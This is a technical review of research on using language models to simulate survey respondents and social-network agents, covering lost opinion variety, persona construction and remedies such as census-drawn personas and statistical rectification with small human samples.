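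A single model can also exaggerate some gaps between groups and shrink others, depending on the attribute that defines the groups. In the European data, the models gave personal values more weight, and country less, than people's real answers justified. Grouping the simulated respondents by values would probably exaggerate the gaps, while grouping them by country might make the gaps too small.

This could also partly explain Pew's errors on Republicans and Black adults. A model that relies too much on party or race would miss people whose views are unusual for their group, though a wrong estimate of the group's average would also produce errors.

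### Combinations of opinions

A panel can match a population's totals on every question and still contain unrealistic people. Suppose half of a population goes to church, half supports a ban on Sunday trading, and these are mostly the same people. A panel could match both totals even if none of its churchgoers supported the ban.

In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) looked for this kind of error using two surveys of Americans, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. They took 100 questions from each survey and tested six language models. For each of hundreds of demographic groups, they generated 100 respondents and compared them with the real people in that group. Before each new question, they also gave the model up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers so that the person's opinions could be consistent.

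They treated each person's full set of answers as a point, then measured how far each real person was from the nearest simulated one:

respondent coverage gap = d₉₅(people → simulated people) / d₉₅(people → other people)

Here d₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the distances, so the measure focuses on the people the panel represents worst. A value near 1 means the simulated people cover the real ones about as well as another human sample would. Higher values mean the panel leaves out some kinds of people. Kumagae and Kaneko also recalculated the gap after adjusting the simulated answers to match the human totals for each question.

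| Source of answers | World Values Survey | After adjustment | Election Studies | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.37 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.18 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Random answers with human totals | 1.16 | – | 1.25 | – |
| Statistical model with linked answers | 1.04 | – | 1.09 | – |

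The random baseline draws each answer separately from the real distribution for the group, so each simulated person's opinions are unrelated to one another. It still covered the real population better than any of the six language models did with the main settings. The comparison is unfair to the language models, because both statistical methods used the answers of the people they had to match. But the result does show how easy it can be to score well on individual questions.

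Some models matched or slightly outperformed the random baseline when they were larger (such as GPT-5.4), reasoned more, or had a full record of the person's earlier answers. None outperformed the statistical model with linked answers.

The language models also failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B's simulated respondents resembled some real respondents but left others unrepresented, which is consistent with a narrow population. On the election questions, Qwen3.5-9B often produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. More variety would not necessarily improve Qwen's panel, because some of its variety was already unrealistic.

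A study found a similar problem outside the United States. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used the profiles of 2,012 Singaporeans from the World Values Survey and had GPT-5.4 answer 30 times for each person. Eight questions were about the effects of immigration, and 19 were about whether various behaviors are ever justifiable. The averages were moderately accurate, but the answers varied too little.

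Lam and colleagues then mapped the real and simulated people's answers separately, using a method that places two answers close together when the same people tend to give both. The maps had little in common. So GPT-5.4 was fairly accurate about how Singaporeans answer each question on average, but poor at reproducing which opinions go together.

The whole experiment was run twice, once with a few questions per request and once with all the questions in a single request. The first method is the usual one, used in 66 of the 75 preprints reviewed. Asking everything at once took 50 hours of computing instead of 335 and cost half as much. It was also at least as accurate, possibly because a model can more easily keep a person's opinions consistent when it gives all the answers together, though this was clearly not enough to reproduce the real pattern.

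### Whether tuning causes the missing disagreement

A model that has learned to give one good answer might also give each persona one typical opinion. Suchecki and Florès consider this a plausible explanation for the low variance in Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, and cite earlier research in which RLHF produced less varied output than supervised fine-tuning did. They say they can't establish that RLHF is the cause, because they had no earlier versions of the models to compare.

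None of the other 2026 panels compared the same model before and after preference tuning either. Doudkin, Kumagae and Kaneko, Lam and colleagues, and Hung and colleagues compared models with people or with other models. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* compares models with and without extra training, but that training used answers from an earlier survey. It helped the models predict which questions would divide people most, although they still underestimated how much people would disagree.

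*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* is still the closest thing to a comparison of models before and after tuning. Its tuned model put nearly all of its probability on one answer to each question, and a panel that responded this way would show almost no disagreement. But the comparison used old models without personas, so it doesn't show how much of the narrowing in a current panel comes from tuning.

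OLMo 3's public checkpoints would allow a fairly simple, direct test of whether preference tuning narrows the range of answers. Researchers could give each checkpoint the same questionnaire, already filled in with a person's profile and a few answers, which is a format that even a base model can continue naturally. They could then compare the probabilities that each checkpoint gives to the possible answers with the real answers of people who share the profile. If the base model's probabilities were about as spread out as people's answers and the spread fell sharply after DPO, preference tuning would be the likely cause. If the base model already put most of its probability on one answer, the cause would have to be the pretraining text or the way the model uses a profile.

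## Variety among simulated individuals and interacting agents

Simulated respondents may give different answers because they represent different individuals or because the model answers at random. If the model answers at random, 150 simulated respondents will give many different answers, but each would also answer differently if asked again. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tried to separate these two kinds of variety, then compared models with and without preference tuning.

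Their first task was to name the color a person most associates with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each simulated person did this twice for each of 199 words. The score for a word was

d = average of |I − P| / √2

where I is the distance between one person's two colors and P is the average distance between different people's colors. Real people scored 15.8 on average.

The formula as printed takes the absolute difference for each person before averaging, so it can give the same score to people with lasting differences and people who answer at random. Suppose red and blue are 40 units apart. If half the people always choose red and half always choose blue, I is 0 for everyone and P is about 20, so d is 14.1. If everyone instead tosses a coin between red and blue, I is 0 for half of them and 40 for the other half. P is still about 20, so d is again 14.1. A lower score could therefore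 just mean that a model's answers became less random.

The second task used questions about ten animals and ten US politicians, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A clustering model then estimated the probability that the population had more than one concept of each word. For real people, this probability was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians.

Murthy and colleagues simulated individuals by raising the temperature to 1.5 or 2.0, or by putting a different text before the question for each simulated person. The text was a persona (race, gender, home town, age and job), a passage on an unrelated topic, or such a passage with its words scrambled. They planned to compare five pairs of 7B models, but some models gave too many invalid answers.

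| Without preference tuning | With preference tuning | Source of preferences | Tasks with usable results for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat | Starling | AI | Both |
| Mistral-Instruct | Zephyr-Mistral | AI | Both |
| Gemma-Instruct | Zephyr-Gemma | AI | Both |
| Llama 2 (base) | Llama 2 Chat | People | Neither |
| Tulu 2 | Tulu 2 DPO | AI | Similarity only |

Preference tuning lowered the color score by 0.495 on average and the probability of multiple concepts by 7.9 percentage points. If the drop of 0.495 is in the same units as the color score, it is only about 3% of the human value. No model's color score came close to the human one, so most of that gap probably existed before preference tuning.

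The pairs also differ in how well they isolate preference tuning. Starling and Tulu 2 DPO were each trained from the model they are paired with. Different developers fine-tuned Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr-Mistral, which share only a base model. Gemma was the main exception to the overall pattern, possibly because Google had already used RLHF on Gemma-Instruct. The final comparison includes neither the only untuned base model nor the only pair that used human preferences.

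Unrelated and scrambled text increased variety more than personas did. Much of the variety a persona adds may therefore come from having different words in the prompt, regardless of what they say about the person.

### Coverage, uniformity and complexity

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured variety with much longer profiles. They gave eight chat models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes, including age, country, politics and hobbies. Each persona answered a 44-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They treated each set of answers as a point in space and used three measures to compare the points with those of 2,058 Americans.

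Coverage is the share of real people who have a simulated person at least as close to them as their kth nearest real neighbor. Suppose five real people score 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 on one scale and k is 1, so each person's nearest real neighbor is 10 points away. If 100 simulated people all score 20, they are within 10 points of the real people at 10, 20 and 30, and coverage is 60%. Moving one simulated person to 5 and another to 35 raises coverage to 100%, even though the other 98 are still identical.

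Uniformity detects this kind of crowding. It uses the Hopkins statistic:

H = A / (A + B)

A is the average distance from a random location to the nearest simulated person, and B is the average distance from a simulated person to the nearest other one. When people are scattered at random, A and B are about equal and H is 0.5. In a population of tight clumps, a random location is usually far from anyone while neighbors are close together, so A is larger than B. If A is 9 and B is 1, H is 0.9. For people standing exactly 10 apart on a long line, B is 10 and A is 2.5, so H is 0.2. Despite the measure's name, a high value means an uneven population.

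Complexity is roughly the number of independent ways in which similar people differ. Suppose anxiety and sociability always rise and fall together, so that everyone lies on a line. Doubling the radius around one person then doubles the number of neighbors inside it. If the two traits vary independently, doubling the radius quadruples the number, and with D independent traits it multiplies the number by 2 to the power D. The measure estimates D from the distances to a person's k nearest neighbors:

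D = −(k − 1) / Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ)

Here rᵢ is the distance to the ith nearest neighbor, and the sum runs from the first neighbor to the one before the kth.

### Results for eight models

The last column of the table shows the average gap between personas described as high and low on a trait, measured in within-group standard deviations.

| Source of answers | Coverage | H | Complexity | Trait gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
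| People | 100% | 0.57 | 14.4 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 0.69 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80% | 0.71 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 44% | 0.68 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64% | 0.70 | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama 8B | 16% | 0.91 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen 32B | 56% | 0.72 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| HER 32B | 38% | 0.65 | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 6% | 0.50 | 22.3 | 1.1 |

People score 100% by definition, since every real person has a real neighbor within the radius. A second human sample would probably score a little lower.

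Seven of the models produced populations that were more clumped and less complex than the human one. MiniMax-M2-Her's personas were evenly spread and very complex, but they covered only 6% of the real people, so most of their variety was absent from the human sample. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely improved coverage or complexity.

The test may have caused some of the clumping. Each profile described the five traits as low, neutral or high, and a model that followed those labels closely would produce clumps. Seven of the complexity scores are between 4.6 and 7.3, not far from five, the number of traits the profiles specified. The personas also came from several countries and deliberately included unusual combinations of attributes, so even perfect simulations might not match an American sample.

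Xiao and colleagues compare the trait gaps with the differences usually found between human groups, which are below 0.5. That is too low a benchmark, because their groups differ by design on the trait being measured. If human scores follow a normal distribution, the top and bottom thirds of people on a trait are about 4.1 standard deviations apart. Qwen3 32B's gap of 13.7 is still more than three times as large.

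A model's results also depended on the task. CoSER-Llama gave the middle answer to 83.7% of the personality items, but it used the widest range of answers of any model when personas judged moral dilemmas. Qwen3 4B had the best coverage on personality, yet on 17 of the 131 moral items, all its personas gave the same answer. There were no human answers to the moral items for comparison.

The personas mentioned their assigned gender in 89% of their free-text introductions and their country in 86%, but their age in only 30% and their social class in 23%. MiniMax-M2-Her's introductions were the most complex, but about 83% of the variation in their language was between repeated introductions by the same persona. Murthy and colleagues' color test was meant to detect this problem, where outputs vary mostly without reflecting differences between individuals.

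Four of the models had extra training for role-play. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on literary characters to make CoSER-Llama reduced coverage from 47% to 16%. Similar fine-tuning reduced Qwen3 32B's coverage from 64% to 56%, and coverage was 38% in HER, which also had reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the model with 56% coverage themselves to approximate HER's intermediate stage. All these models had already been through post-training, so the results don't show what their original preference tuning did.

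### Longer profiles and more varied opinions

Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested whether longer profiles produce more varied opinions. Seven chat models answered 100 open-ended questions, both without a persona and as 20 people, each described at four levels of detail. Another model extracted the individual opinions from the answers, and Yao measured the average distance in meaning between them.

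| Level | Example | Effect on variety compared with the level above |
|---|---|---|
| None | A helpful assistant | – |
| Role | An elementary school teacher | Large increase in all seven models |
| Basic | Sarah Johnson, 34, a Black teacher in Atlanta | No consistent change, and a decrease in three models |
| Mid | Education, income, marriage, religion and politics added | Almost none |
| Pro | A life story of about 150 words added | Increase in all seven models |

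For most models, a one-sentence job description produced most of the total gain. In a small blinded test, people also judged the Role answers broader more often than the Basic ones (38% against 29%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The measure rises with any spread of opinions, whether or not real people hold them. For example, a teacher who relates every question to the classroom would raise it. Yao acknowledges this and does not compare the opinions with those of a human population.

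*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) reports the more negative result that personas became more alike as their descriptions became more complex, both in the models' internal representations and in their behavior. The two findings are compatible, because a life story could give each person more to talk about while making the differences between people smaller.

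### Simulations with a cast written by a model

A simulation of interacting agents could reproduce a model's narrow default persona if the designer has the model write the agents' profiles. Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT-4 to write the profiles in *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*. The two agents shown in the paper are Leo, a 35-year-old software developer who is analytical and persistent, and Olivia, a 29-year-old data scientist who is curious and logical. Each profile also included a score for how readily the agent accepts rumors.

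The agents posted messages to their friends and then indicated which of four rumors they believed. The rumors spread less when Hu and colleagues made all the agents reluctant to accept them. This shows that the agents' credulity affects how far rumors spread, but the researchers didn't test whether age or job does.

A modest change in the mix of agents could decide whether a rumor spreads. Suppose every agent has ten friends, and that credulous friends believe and repeat a rumor 15% of the time and skeptical friends 5% of the time. With equal numbers of each, every believer convinces one new person on average. If a model makes 80% of the agents skeptical, the average falls to 0.7 and the rumor dies out. If it makes 80% credulous, the average rises to 1.3 and the rumor can keep spreading.

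In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite news articles 30 times in a row, using the same persona each time. An auditor checked how many of ten facts could still be recovered. Averaged over the rewrites and ten articles, chains of young parents lost 5.5 facts, while chains of investigative journalists or medical experts lost fewer than two. The researchers call an average loss above three "propaganda", but rewrites that only leave out details would count too. They also chose the 21 personas themselves, so the experiment shows the effect of repeating one persona, not the effect of a model's default persona.

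The party makeup of the agents can also distort a measure of polarization. Michailidis and colleagues measured polarization in their simulated social network with the E-I index, which is the share of ties between parties minus the share within them. If agents choose whom to follow at random, a large network split evenly between two parties has an index of 0. If 90% of the agents belong to one party, only 18% of ties cross party lines and the index is −0.64. The network looks segregated although no agent prefers its own party. It would also look realistic, because US state legislators on Twitter have a similar index of −0.57, based on the 21.5% of their ties observed to cross party lines.

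None of these studies traces the effect of a default persona on a simulation's outcome. To do so, researchers would have to run the same simulation with two casts, one written freely by a model and one drawn from official statistics, and use the same model to play the agents in both. They could then have a base model and its tuned version each write a cast to see whether post-training made a difference.

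### Agents that drift towards the model's own view

Agents with different profiles can also come to act alike because the same model simulates them all. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had a model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, with instructions that fixed their positions on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. The agents debated these topics and repeatedly rated, from 0 to 10, how serious each problem was. A default agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American", showed the model's own leaning.

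The simulated partisans moved towards the default agent's view, even in debates that agent didn't join. On three of the four topics, the default view was closer to the Democrats' view, so the Republicans made most of the concessions. Two Republicans debating each other also became more moderate, as did two Democrats. In a comparable study of people in England, discussion among like-minded partisans made them more polarized.

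Taubenfeld and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers written from a Republican perspective. The agents kept their original life stories, but their ratings in the debates moved in a Republican direction. This is good evidence that training can change a simulated society even when the agents' life stories stay the same. But the training was deliberately political and changed a default opinion, so the experiment can't show what ordinary preference tuning does to default personas.

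The same drift could stop a rumor from spreading. In Hu and colleagues' simulation, most agents dismissed rumors about history or engineering, probably because the model knew they were false. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that agents tended to agree on the scientifically accurate view. The agents split into camps only after the researchers prompted them to favor information that confirmed their existing beliefs. A simulation with this tendency would make a false rumor look easier to correct than it is.

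### Convergence during a conversation

People also become more alike when they talk, so convergence alone doesn't show that a simulation is wrong. In a simple model of human opinion, each person repeatedly adopts a weighted average of the group's opinions, so nobody can end up outside the range of opinions the group started with. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that, on questions with a correct answer, agents from some model families leave that range, which averaging can't explain.

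If two Republican agents in a debate moved equally towards the average of their opinions, that average would stay the same. Over 40 debates, it shifted towards the model's default view, so the agents were not simply compromising with each other. Asking each agent the same question several times without a debate would show how much of the shift depends on conversation.

Interaction can also make a small shared bias much larger. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with an equation from physics that researchers also use for human groups:

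m(t + 1) = tanh[β(J · m(t) + h)]

Here m is the share of agents choosing one of two options minus the share choosing the other, J is the strength of conformity, h is the bias each agent starts with, and a higher β means less randomness. If βh is 0.05, agents who never interact split about 52.5 to 47.5. The split settles at 55 to 45 with weak conformity (βJ = 0.5) and at 94 to 6 with stronger conformity (βJ = 1.5).

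In one of Okawa's experiments, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano discussed which stocks to buy. At low temperatures, they agreed within one or two rounds on portfolios concentrated in US companies. Higher temperatures weakened this effect, and mixing different kinds of agents made this consensus less likely. A default too slight to matter when simulated respondents answer a survey separately could therefore dominate the results when they talk to each other.

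Yao's experiment also included group discussions. Going from no persona to the longest profile increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46% when agents answered separately, but by only 15% when five of them discussed the question. Seeing one another's answers may have made the agents more alike. But the discussions had five personas and the separate answers came from as many as 20, which could explain part of the difference. A cleaner test would compare the first round of each discussion, before the agents had seen any other answers, with the last.

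Michailidis and colleagues measured their agents before any interaction and found exaggerated differences between the parties rather than sameness. When agents had full profiles, the gap between their feelings towards their own party and the other one was about 15 points larger, on a 100-point scale, than among the survey respondents the profiles described. Every Democratic agent called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats. These agents then formed a network with almost no ties between the parties.

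Removing the partisan statements only from the agents' public biographies, which other agents read before deciding whom to follow, changed the network very little. The large increase in ties mentioned earlier required changing the agents' own prompts as well. The segregation therefore came mostly from the instructions each agent had before interacting with others. Those instructions were based on real people's survey answers, so even a simulated population with accurate demographics can form an unrealistic society.

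## Ways of widening a synthetic population

Some remedies for a narrow synthetic population change who is in it and others change how its members answer, so a remedy for composition error may do nothing about response error. Statistical rectification corrects the final estimate without changing the simulated population.

### Personas drawn from official statistics

The most direct way to reduce composition error is to stop the language model from choosing people's demographics. NVIDIA does this in Nemotron-Personas, a family of datasets that includes the Korean one Song and Hong examined. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* puts the total at about 53 million personas from seven countries. A program draws each person's attributes from a probabilistic graphical model, a set of linked probability tables. It might draw an age first, and then a marital status from the table for that age. A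 language model then writes several descriptions of the person, on subjects such as work, travel and family. NVIDIA counts each description as a persona, so the million people in the Korean set become seven million personas.

This method avoids defaults like Marcus Chen. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* lists about 970,000 different full names and more than 560 occupations. But the tables include only the links between attributes the designers put in. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes the software, says the US version encodes "selected" joint distributions. The documentation for the Korean set states that sex, income, education and field of study each affect occupation independently.

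Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared the Korean set with official figures. Age, sex and province matched closely, but occupation was too weakly associated with sex and field of study. Cramér's V between sex and occupation was 0.21, compared with 0.36 in the labor statistics, and the share of women in male-dominated occupational groups was two to three times too high. The results for sex depend partly on how Bae sorted the job titles. Between field of study and occupation, V was 0.08 instead of 0.24. Military service hardly varied with age, although South Korea conscripts young men.

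The links between attributes can be too weak as well as too strong. *PersonaFactory* draws occupations independently of region because, in early tests, the most common jobs for Swiss personas were watchmaker and software engineer. This removes the stereotype, but it also removes real differences, such as the larger share of farmers in some countries.

The model still generates any persona details that the census tables don't specify. In the elections that Li and colleagues simulated, these details changed the vote even though age, sex, race and state matched the census.

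### Covering rare people or matching population shares

In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) try to include as many kinds of people as possible, however rare. They start with a short description, such as "clients of food delivery apps in London". A language model proposes two or three traits on which these people might differ, such as budget, and writes a questionnaire about those traits. A program called a generator assigns each person a rough position on each trait, then uses a language model to turn those positions into full descriptions.

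The personas answer the questionnaire, and the researchers score how widely their answers spread. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite and improve code, then changes the generator and keeps the highest-scoring versions. After 500 rounds, the result is a program that can produce a new population for each subject.

Paglieri and colleagues checked the result against real people by giving 100 personas from each method a Big Five personality questionnaire and comparing their answers with those of 1,000 human respondents. Coverage is the share of the human distribution that the personas span. A lower KL divergence means that each kind of answer is about as common among the personas as among the humans.

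| Source of personas | Coverage | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Diversity prompting | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| A name and nothing else | 28.1% | 5.03 |

For diversity prompting, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the original generator to produce more varied personas, without the evolutionary search. Adding the search covered about nine percentage points more of the human distribution than diversity prompting alone, which is useful but still leaves more than a third of it uncovered.

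Paglieri and colleagues tested their own method, and the test probably favored it. The Big Five questionnaire was one of four examples they used when generating the training questionnaires, though they didn't train on the human answers. The generator also receives a list of traits to vary, whereas the Nemotron personas were drawn at random from a fixed dataset. Because the comparison covers only personality, it doesn't show whether the 100 people included any pensioners or farm workers.

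Covering rare kinds of people and matching population shares are different goals. Suppose 5% of people are very calm, 20% fairly calm, 50% average, 20% fairly anxious and 5% very anxious. A generator that spreads 100 personas evenly across these groups would produce 20 of each. This is good for testing an app, because 20 very anxious users would try it instead of five. But a simple average of the answers would give very anxious people four times their proper influence.

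Paglieri and colleagues point out that a population with full coverage can later be resampled to match any target. In this example, the weights would be 0.25 for the two extreme groups, 1 for the next two and 2.5 for the middle group, which reduces the effective sample size from 100 to about 60. The researcher would also have to know each group's real share of the population, but official statistics rarely include how anxious people are. The right goal depends on the task, as does the choice of benchmark.

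When the goal is to match the shares in the target data, too much variety is also an error. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models vary more than that data, and that fine-tuning can move models closer to it whether they vary too little or too much.

### Asking for several people at once

Verbalized Sampling needs only a different prompt. Zhang and colleagues designed it to counter the narrowing they attribute to typicality bias. The user asks the model for five responses, each with a probability, sampled either from the full range or only from responses with a probability below 10%. For a synthetic population, the user would ask for five customers and their probabilities instead of one customer.

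They reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical answer to any request. If asked for one customer, it describes the most typical person, but even the most typical list of five customers with probabilities has to include several people, and the probabilities may be close to those the base model learned.

In creative writing, output from Verbalized Sampling was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as output from direct requests, and the method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. Zhang and colleagues also asked for the name of a US state, and direct requests mostly produced a few states, such as California and Texas. With Verbalized Sampling, the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet stated were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. A synthetic population should instead match how many people live in each state.

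Later tests suggest that asking for a list of answers matters more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, coverage was 92.8% for the plain request and 87.2% for the same request with probabilities. For an 8B Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

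Increasing variety can also reduce quality. *Creative Priming* (2026) tests its own method against Verbalized Sampling, which produced the more varied answers on all four newer models tested. But with Verbalized Sampling, GPT-5.4's quality score fell to 85.2, from 89.7 with direct requests.

*Sample What You Say* (2026) cites evidence that tuned models can describe a distribution correctly but collapse to one answer when asked to draw from it, and that this gets worse at each stage of post-training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tried telling a model about its own record, for example that 94.5% of its answers over 200 runs had been the digit 3. It is simpler to have the model state the probabilities and let ordinary software make the draws. Those probabilities would still be the model's estimates, so official figures are better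 where they exist.

### Lives written by a base model

Another approach is to use a model that has never been through post-training. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, a Berkeley dissertation, argues that base models are better at simulating people because they learned from the writing of a huge number of different authors. One chapter presents Anthology, a method that Kang and colleagues first published in 2024. It has four steps:

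1. A base model answers an open question such as "Tell me about yourself", which produces a life story, or backstory. The researchers released about 10,000 of these.
2. The model continues each backstory by answering questions about age, education and other demographics. It answers several times, because a story may not settle every detail.
3. The researchers match backstories to the real participants in a survey.
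4. The model reads each matched backstory, with the participant's demographics added, and answers the survey as that person.

A match's score is the product of the probabilities that the backstory's author has each of the participant's attributes. If a story's author has an 80% chance of being over 65 and a 50% chance of having no degree, the story scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for a participant with both attributes. In the "greedy" version, each participant gets the highest-scoring story, even if another participant already has it, so a population with few suitable stories can contain many copies of the same person.

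The stories can be much less cheerful than the biographies tuned models write. One narrator, in their sixties, recalls going to school hungry and says some people might consider them homeless.

Kang tested the method on three Pew Research Center surveys. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, where lower is better. The backstory rows use greedy matching, and the last row compares random halves of the human sample with each other.

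| Model and persona | Food and medicine | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, short biography | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B, backstory | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, short biography | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, backstory | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

With Mixtral, Anthology's backstories did worse than short biographies on two of the three surveys, so the figures for that model don't support Kang's conclusion that Anthology consistently outperforms the other methods. With Llama, the gains were small compared with the remaining gap between the model's answers and the human ones.

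The choice between a base model and a tuned one made a much bigger difference. On the food and medicine survey, replacing the base version of Llama 3 70B with the chat version increased the distance from 0.254 to 0.462 with short biographies, and from 0.227 to 0.413 with backstories. This is a more direct comparison than the older one between OpenAI models, because both versions answered as personas. But it covers all of post-training, so it can't show how much of the increase came from preference tuning.

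Base models are harder to control, and Kang suggests a compromise called a tandem model. The base model writes several candidate replies, and a tuned model picks one without editing it. In tests on online conversations, the resulting text was about as similar to human text as the base model's own. Both methods require access to a base model, and many companies don't release theirs.

### Details from real people

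Keeping the chat model and writing more detailed personas would be easier. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) used 100 creative writing prompts and 100 personas to compare full descriptions, such as a PR manager with knowledge of press releases for influencers, with shortened ones, such as "a PR manager".

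One of their measures was the compression ratio, the size of a text divided by its size after compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a lower ratio means more varied wording. For DeepSeek V3, the ratio was 2.36 without a persona, 2.30 with a short one and 2.27 with a full one. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 2.77 without a persona and 2.71 with either kind. Limiting the length of Llama's answers without using a persona reduced the ratio to 2.57, though compression ratios also depend on length. These results are about variety in wording, not in kinds of people, but they give little reason to expect much from adding more invented detail to personas.

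Adding detail about real people helps much more. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used an AI interviewer to ask 1,052 US adults about their lives and their views on society for about two hours each. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads what a person said and predicts their answers to the General Social Survey. The researchers removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

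| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Short paragraph written by the person | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographics were barely more accurate than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. The original version of this study produced digital twins with a relative accuracy of 85%, a figure that *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) also cites. By that measure, the current interview agents score about 87%, but always choosing the most common answer would score about 75%.

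The interviews and surveys together also made the simulated population more varied. The standard deviation of its answers rose to 87% of the human level, from 70% with demographics alone. The gap in accuracy between political groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points. In five experiments, the median factor by which the simulations exaggerated the effects fell from 8.2 to 4.9. Predictions of choices in economic games did not improve.

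This remedy mainly addresses response error, since recruitment determines who is in the population. It is also fairly expensive, as Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of surveys, about $63,000 in total. Shorter interviews may be enough, because accuracy was still 67.1% after they removed 80% of each transcript.

### Correcting the result with a small human sample

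Statistical rectification uses a small human survey to estimate how wrong the simulation is, then corrects the total. In a common version called prediction-powered inference, the estimate is

θ̂ = λ · (1/N) Σ ŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − λ · ŷⱼ)

The first sum covers N people whose answers come only from the model. The second covers n people who answered the real survey. For each of them, yⱼ is the person's answer and ŷⱼ is the model's prediction. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the model. When λ is 0, the estimate is the average of the human answers.

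Suppose a model simulates 10,000 people and 67% of them support a policy. In a survey of 100 other people, 54% support it, but the model predicted 66% for those people. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 67% + (54% − 66%) = 55%.

The correction removes the bias if the human sample is representative, but the result isn't always more precise than the human survey alone. Suppose people are evenly split on a question, and a model whose predictions are also evenly split is right about 70% of them. The variance of the human answers is 0.25. With λ = 1, the formula depends on the differences between the answers and predictions, whose variance is 0.30, so using the model would make the estimate less precise.

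A smaller λ solves this problem, but the gain is usually modest. With a very large simulated sample and the best λ, the effective size of the human sample is 1/(1 − ρ²) times its actual size, where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions. Suchecki and Florès found a correlation of 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would increase the effective sample size by about 8.5%.

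Real tests have produced gains of about that size. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, used four small models and 100 human answers to estimate Americans' daily calorie intake and their average answers to two opinion questions. Without correction, the average error was between 35% and 86%, depending on how the models produced the answers. With the best λ, it fell to between 3% and 5%. But the effective sample size rose by only 1% to 7% on average, so nearly all the precision came from the 100 human answers. Fixing λ at 1 reduced the effective sample size by 32% to 43%.

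Rectification is still valuable because it prevents a bad simulation from producing a badly wrong total, although it doesn't make the individual simulated people more accurate. Krsteski and colleagues found that when human answers are scarce, it is better to use most of them for rectification than for fine-tuning the model.

### Which remedies can restore a missing group

Reweighting only works for groups that are present, and whether a group is present can depend on how finely researchers divide the population. When Song and Hong divided the Korean data using six age bands, no group was empty, but Bae used single years of age and found that some provinces had no men of certain ages between 90 and 97.

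| Remedy | Can it add an absent group? |
|---|---|
| Reweighting | No |
| Rectification | No, although it can correct the total if the human sample includes the group |
| Verbalized Sampling | Sometimes, but the user doesn't control which groups appear |
| Official statistics | Yes, if the tables include the group |
| Persona Generators | Yes, if the group differs on one of the chosen traits |
| Base-model backstories | Yes, if the base model writes such lives; matching only selects from those it has written |
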